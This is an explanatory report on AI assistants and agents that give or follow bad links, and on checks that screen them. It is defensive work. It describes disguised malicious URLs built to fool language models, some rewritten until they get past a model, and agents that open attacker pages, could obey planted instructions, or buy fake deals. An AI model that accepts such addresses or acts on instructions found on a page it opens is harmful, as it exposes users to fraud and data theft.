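The interviews show how a confidence score could mislead users about a link. Some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". If an assistant put "90% confident" beside a link to a bank's login page, users could take it to mean that the page exists, that it belongs to the bank, or that somebody has found it safe.

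Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. The inspection tasks similarly made people reject more genuine links. Another study they cite found that people paid more attention to evidence they could expand inside the answer than to links they had to open. An assistant could show a site's owner and age in the same way, but none of these studies tested this.

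### An inspection task in an AI answer

Suppose a Wells Fargo customer clicks a link to the fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites that Perplexity once provided. The assistant asks her to type the domain she wants to visit. She types wellsfargo[.]com from memory, and the assistant tells her that the link leads to google[.]com.

The table applies the same task to other bad links that assistants have given. The outcomes follow from how the task works and are not test results.

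| Link | What the user would probably type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| userportal[.]wellfargoss[.]com, for a regular customer | wellsfargo[.]com | The assistant shows the mismatch |
| us-stussy[.]com, for a first-time shopper | us-stussy[.]com, copied from the answer | The link passes |
| A phantom domain made of a bank's name and "business" | The same domain, since it looks right | The link usually passes |
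| russellbromleyofficials[.]com, for a closed shop | The same domain, or the shop's old one | The link passes, or the user learns only that the old site has gone |
| A missing page on a genuine site | The genuine domain | The link passes, and the user sees an error |
| solanaapis[.]com, inside a program | Nothing, because nobody clicks | The task never appears |

Selecting from a list would help the Stüssy shopper only if the list included stussy[.]com. To include it, the assistant would have to identify the right address, and it could then give her that link or block the wrong one without asking her to choose.

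The task would therefore mainly protect people returning to a bank or shop they know. It would also need redesigning for phones, which Lain and colleagues leave to future work.

### Delay, annoyance and habit

The cost of these tasks depends on how rare bad links are. If *b* is the share of links that are bad, and *d* is the drop in the share of bad links that people follow, then preventing one visit to a bad site takes

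1 / (*b* × *d*)

tasks on average. In Netcraft's test of login questions, *b* was 0.28%. In the email experiment, *d* was 39.5 percentage points. If both figures held for an AI assistant, users would have to complete about 900 tasks to prevent one visit. At ten seconds each, that is two and a half hours. They would also turn away from about 75 genuine links that they would otherwise have opened.

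Two and a half hours of tasks could still save time overall. If a victim loses ten hours, as Herley assumed, the tasks break even if a quarter of the prevented visits would have ended in such a loss, leaving aside the trouble of rejected genuine links. In shopping, about 50 tasks would be enough to prevent one visit if *d* stayed the same and one link in 20 were bad, which is roughly how often assistants recommended a risky site in Podqi's test. But *d* would be much smaller for first-time shoppers, who often can't supply the right domain, so the tasks would work worst for them even though shopping is where they would be needed most often.

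Participants in the email experiment mostly found the tasks useful and easy, though retyping annoyed them more than the other tasks did. But they were paid volunteers who did only a handful of tasks. Someone who has to retype a bank's address every time they pay a bill may feel differently.

Habituation could do more harm than annoyance. People stop noticing things they see repeatedly, and they learn the quickest way past an obstacle. With retyping, that means copying the address on the screen without thinking about where it leads. A person who does this will reproduce a false address correctly and never see a warning. This is a guess based on how the task works.

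Existing studies are too short to test whether fatigue makes these measures less effective. In the follow-up to the inspection experiment, people handled 25 emails in up to half an hour. Those given the inspection tasks followed 48.8% of the phishing links, up from 35.0% in the shorter session. The control group's rate also rose, from 74.5% to 83.3%, so the tasks can't fully explain the increase. The hospital trial lasted eight months and found no sign of fatigue, since people completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones. But few people were paying attention at the start, so there was little room for a decline. The company's warnings appeared at most eight times in 15 months, so that trial can't show what effect daily warnings would have.

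The best long-term evidence that users stay alert comes from their reporting of suspicious emails. In a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, a company gave its employees a button for reporting such emails, and they used it at a steady rate throughout. About 29% of participants reported at least one email, and 68% of reports were accurate. The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably come within five minutes.

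A similar button beside the links in an AI answer would let a few alert users protect the rest, if the company acted on their reports. It would probably work more slowly than in an office, because a phishing campaign reaches many colleagues at about the same time, while a fake shop may appear in one person's answer today and another's next week.

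## Can software check the links instead?

Software can remove links to pages that don't exist and to malicious sites that someone has reported. It's harder for software to catch new fake sites, which have no record, and links to a legitimate site that isn't the one the user wanted. Asking a language model to judge an address is a weak safeguard, at least with older models. In the largest test, twelve models from 2025 or earlier accepted between 33% and nearly 100% of disguised malicious addresses.

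### What each check catches

The company that runs an assistant can check a link before showing it, and the app or browser can check it again when the user clicks. The simplest check is whether the address exists. A program looks up the host name and requests the page, which detects dead pages and empty phantom domains but may also reject a few genuine sites that block automated requests. However, a phantom domain starts to pass this check when it becomes dangerous. The postal marketplace address that Unit 42's models generated would have failed on 8 March 2026 and passed on 31 March, when the fake shop opened.

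An assistant that searches the web can also compare each link in its answer with the pages its search returned, and drop any that don't match. This takes only simple text matching, and would remove the links that models with search still invent. But a match doesn't show that a retrieved page is trustworthy. Netcraft recounts that in February 2026 a technology journalist used one page on his own website to get several major search engines to name him the best in his profession at eating hot dogs.

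Registration records show when someone registered a domain, and sometimes who. A login page on a domain registered yesterday is suspicious, but honest new shops have new domains too. A criminal can also buy an older domain, or put a fake page on Google Sites and benefit from the age of google[.]com. Many owners hide their names behind a privacy service, but other details can still link their sites. Unit 42 found two fake betting sites that the same person had registered within 18 minutes of each other, using the same registrar, name servers and privacy service.

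A blocklist contains addresses that people or scanners have identified as malicious. An assistant could have removed the 0.61% of Unit 42's URLs that threat databases already listed with a simple lookup. That figure can't show how many malicious URLs the databases missed, because Unit 42 used the same databases to decide which URLs were malicious.

For a large bank, the strongest check is a list of its official domains. If the list contains wellsfargo[.]com, a program can reject the misspelled copy, the fake page on Google Sites and an honest business with a similar name. But somebody has to maintain the list, which is hard for a bank with a thousand domains and harder for millions of small shops. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted domain can lead to a criminal's.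 A program therefore has to check the final destination. OpenAI also warns that a strict list would produce frequent false alarms, and people would learn to click through them.

The table shows how the five checks would probably handle each kind of bad link. These are deductions, not test results.

| Bad link | Does it exist? | Did the search return it? | Is the domain new? | Is it on a blocklist? | Is it an official domain? |
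|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead page on a real site | Stopped | Stopped if invented | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong organisation | Passes | Stopped if invented | Usually passes | Passes | Stopped |
| Phantom domain, still empty | Stopped | Stopped | No record to check | Passes | Stopped |
| Phantom domain in criminal hands | Passes | Stopped until search finds it | Stopped at first | Passes at first | Stopped |
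| Look-alike domain | Passes | Passes if retrieved | Stopped at first | Stopped once reported | Stopped |
| Fake page on a respectable host | Passes | Passes if retrieved | Passes | Stopped once reported | Stopped |
| Clone of a closed retailer | Passes | Passes if retrieved | Stopped at first | Stopped once reported | Only if the list records the closure |

The last column looks best, but it applies only to organisations on the list. For a shop that isn't listed, the program has to rely on the other four checks.

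### Sites with no record

Blocklists and reputation scores depend on a site's history. Somebody has to encounter a malicious site before a list can include it, and a newly registered phantom domain has no history. Unit 42 saw such domains host malicious content within hours of registration. The criminal behind the fake marketplace had prepared the site's files before registering the domain. Some attackers delay detection further by showing automated scanners a harmless page and human visitors the fake one.

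Unit 42 aims to find the domains that models invent before criminals do. Its program collects them from two models, using the brand prompts described earlier. It gives priority to domains that a model produces even at its most predictable setting, and to those that both models produce for the same prompt. Unregistered domains go on a watch list of about 250,000 names.

The program then monitors new registrations. When one matches a name on the list, the program examines the page and compares the registration details with the brand's usual ones. If the brand registered the domain, the program takes it off the list.

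Unit 42 reports that it predicted domains 18 to 51 days before criminals registered them, including 23 days for the fake marketplace and 51 for the malicious postal app. The domains were empty during those weeks, so there was nothing to block. Once a domain was registered, the program could examine the site at once instead of waiting for a victim to report it. It detected the marketplace's registration the same day and the app's within hours.

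This is promising, but Unit 42 describes only six cases, and in one of them, the bank in the United Arab Emirates, the fraudster was 11 months ahead of the program. Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the 250,000 domains were later registered by honest owners, so the false alarm rate is unknown. It also doesn't count the fake sites that appeared under names the program hadn't predicted. The test covered global brands, not the small shops and credit unions whose addresses models have to guess more often.

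An AI company may be better placed than an outside security firm to use this method, because it knows which model its customers use and could record the nonexistent domains that the model has actually given them.

### A filter for finished answers

Luo and colleagues built a filter that checks an AI search tool's answer before the user sees it. A program based on a language model runs the filter using two tools. The first uses GPT-4o to look for phishing, malware, scams and other risks, and to write warnings or suggest safer alternatives. The second is a statistical classifier that scores each link on 16 features of its address, its domain and the page's code. The researchers trained it on 5,000 phishing addresses and 5,000 legitimate ones.

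The filter was tested on 70 high-risk answers, ten from each of seven AI search tools. A language model with the same instructions but no classifier left 64 of them high risk, while the full filter left 12. One answer gave a malicious site as the official place to download the messaging app LINE. GPT-4o didn't flag the site but the classifier did, and the filter recommended Google's and Apple's app stores instead.

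Even when the filter succeeded, the bad link could stay on the screen, because the filter kept the original answer and added warnings and alternatives to it. The user still had to read and act on these.

The filter also kept a lot of good information from users. According to the paper's text, the filter labelled 34.42% of harmless links as malicious. But that figure comes from dividing the 368 wrongly flagged links by all 1,069 links, including the harmful ones, so the real false alarm rate must be higher. The counts for Grok are impossible because they include 138 risky links out of a total of 70. For the other six tools, the filter wrongly flagged about 55% of the harmless links and missed about 2% of the harmful ones.

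Suppose a filter with those rates checked an assistant's 10,000 links, 28 of them malicious, as in Netcraft's 2026 test of login questions. It would catch about 27 malicious links and flag about 5,500 harmless ones. Luo and colleagues blame the false alarms mainly on the classifier's inaccuracy, but argue that such strict filtering creates no further safety concerns. That seems too generous, because people who see warnings on about half of all links will soon ignore them. However, the harmless links used to test the filter came from answers that also cited harmful sites, so it might do better on ordinary answers.

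The researchers also excluded a difficult kind of fake from the test, in which a criminal adds a page or subdomain to a harmless domain. The fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites is an example.

### Can a language model judge an address?

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a sample from its collection of 61,845 disguised addresses. Each address used the domain of a real malicious website, with reassuring words or a famous name in the subdomain, path or query. A short message presented it as, for example, the official page for tracking a parcel. The model was instructed to watch for attacks and had to decide whether to accept the link.

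Acceptance rates ranged from 32.9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 99.9% for Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. On average, the models accepted 61% of the addresses that imitated a well-known site and 72% of those that contained a claim such as "this is a popular food delivery service", which is not evidence because the site's owner wrote it. They accepted weather sites most often and parcel and food delivery sites less often, perhaps because deliveries involve money and home addresses.

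Whenever a model accepted 10% or less of the addresses in one of the ten settings, the researchers rewrote the addresses to get more of them past it. Before the rewriting, GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted about 14%, less than half its final figure. The final figure has some value because a determined criminal can revise an address in the same way, but the lower one is a better guide to attacks that nobody has tuned to a particular model.

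The benchmark is weak evidence about the models people use now, because the newest model tested came out in September 2025. Among models of known size, the larger ones tended to do better, so current models may well do much better. But one of the oldest models got the best result, which may reflect caution more than skill. The main test included no genuine links, so a model that rejected every link would have got a perfect score.

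Kong and colleagues made a filter called URLGuard by training a small model on 280 examples. It reduced acceptance from 98% to 17% on average across nine settings, but the filter is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many genuine links it rejected.

Ordinary software can find a URL's registered domain exactly, without a language model, by using a public list of endings such as co[.]uk. This works however many famous names the rest of the address contains. The model's judgment matters more when deciding whether that domain belongs to the organisation the user wants, and *MalURLBench* tests little of that.

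### What the companies promise

OpenAI designed its main link check to stop the leaks of personal details described earlier. The company keeps an index of public web addresses, compiled without access to anyone's conversations. If the exact URL is in the index, ChatGPT can open the page automatically. If not, ChatGPT may try another site or warn the user that the link isn't verified. A feature called Safe Url checks requests for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it asks the user to confirm the request or blocks it. OpenAI also uses Safe Url in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its tool for longer research tasks.

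An invented link would usually fail the index check, because no crawler has visited a page that doesn't exist. But a fake shop that the crawler has visited would pass. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't guarantee a page's content is trustworthy.

Gemini has a detector for suspicious URLs based on Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. When someone asks Gemini to use a document, it first checks the document for suspicious links. According to Google, the user may then see a notice that Gemini excluded some content for security reasons. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* still advises people to avoid clicking links from untrustworthy sources. That advice is less useful for a link that Gemini recommends than for one in a stranger's email.

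Microsoft checks links when a user clicks them. Gandhi (2025), in *SafeLinks Protection for Links Generated by M365 Copilot Chat and Office Apps*, explains that Copilot Chat looks up a link's reputation for every user. Organisations that pay for Microsoft's Defender service get its Safe Links protection, which also lets their security staff see who clicked which links. Checking at the click helps with phantom domains, since a site can turn malicious after the assistant writes its answer, but a site with no record may still pass.

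Copilot Chat used to remove some links from its answers. It now keeps links that appear in the material behind the answer, which gives users more sources but makes it more important to check links when users click them. Miller (2025), in *Defender for Office 365 Protects M365 Copilot Chat*, writes that the warnings users see encourage them to cancel, so users still make part of the decision.

In its advice about web search, Anthropic points Claude users to citations they can check themselves. Perplexity and Copilot both gave malicious links in Netcraft's 2026 test. Netcraft counted links in answers, so its figures can't show whether clicking one would have triggered a warning.

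### When an agent follows the link

An AI agent is an assistant that also acts, for example by opening pages, running code or buying things. The user may see only the result, not the address. Unit 42 considers agents a more serious target for phantom domains than people. A person who lands on a phishing page still has to type a password or download a file, whereas an agent that opens a page could follow a criminal's instructions or send out secrets without any human decision.

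In an example from Unit 42, a developer asks an assistant how to set up notifications for a software project, and the assistant recommends sending them to api[.]build-notifier[.]io, an address it has made up. If a criminal has registered that domain, the project's automated system may send data there every time it runs. Kong and colleagues also gave a web agent called Browser Use disguised addresses for three real advertising sites from their malicious collection, and it opened all three.

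Shopping agents can lose money more directly. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warns that scammers use AI to copy real shops and that agents often can't tell the copies from the originals. *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a November test in which nine models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought the fake deal in 37% of runs, or nearly 2,300 times. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it.

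If each model made the same number of runs, 684, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. Claude Opus's zero purchases in 684 runs would also be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, so it may not be immune. The gap is still far too large to be chance, so the choice of model can matter a great deal. The 37% doesn't measure how often real shoppers lose money, which also depends on how often their agents come across fake deals. Spotting a fake deal is also a different task from spotting a false address.

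Research at the MIT Media Lab suggests why agents may be easy to deceive. When agents chose between otherwise identical products, changes in order, price, ratings or persuasive wording swayed them far more than they swayed people. The experiment involved no fake shops, but fake shops use the same methods. F-Secure asked ChatGPT about a sweater from a scam advertisement, and ChatGPT repeated the claims that the price had dropped from $199 to $59.99 in a retirement sale and that only six were left. It did mention some bad reviews and sensibly recommended paying by credit card, but an agent with a saved card might never pass that advice on.

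Agents have one advantage over people in that they can look up a domain's age and check the domain against an official list before every purchase, and they don't lose concentration because fakes are rare. They protect people only if their makers build in those checks and have the agent stop the purchase when one fails.

### What only the user knows

One argument for keeping users involved is that filters are weakest on new sites. A list of official domains may also leave out a small credit union. A longtime member may know the credit union's address and can reject a fake before it appears in any database.

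Before it pays, an agent can show the shop's name and registered domain so the customer can check them. That would help a customer who asked for a particular shop and knows its address, but it would do little for someone who asked for the cheapest green sweater, because she had no shop in mind to compare with the agent's choice.

Software also can't always tell which site a person means. Many American banks share the name First National Bank. If an assistant sends a customer of one to the login page of another, the link is wrong, but the page exists, the domain is old and official, and no blocklist includes it. Only the customer knows which bank she uses. The assistant could ask her which town her bank is in, and she could answer without reading a URL.
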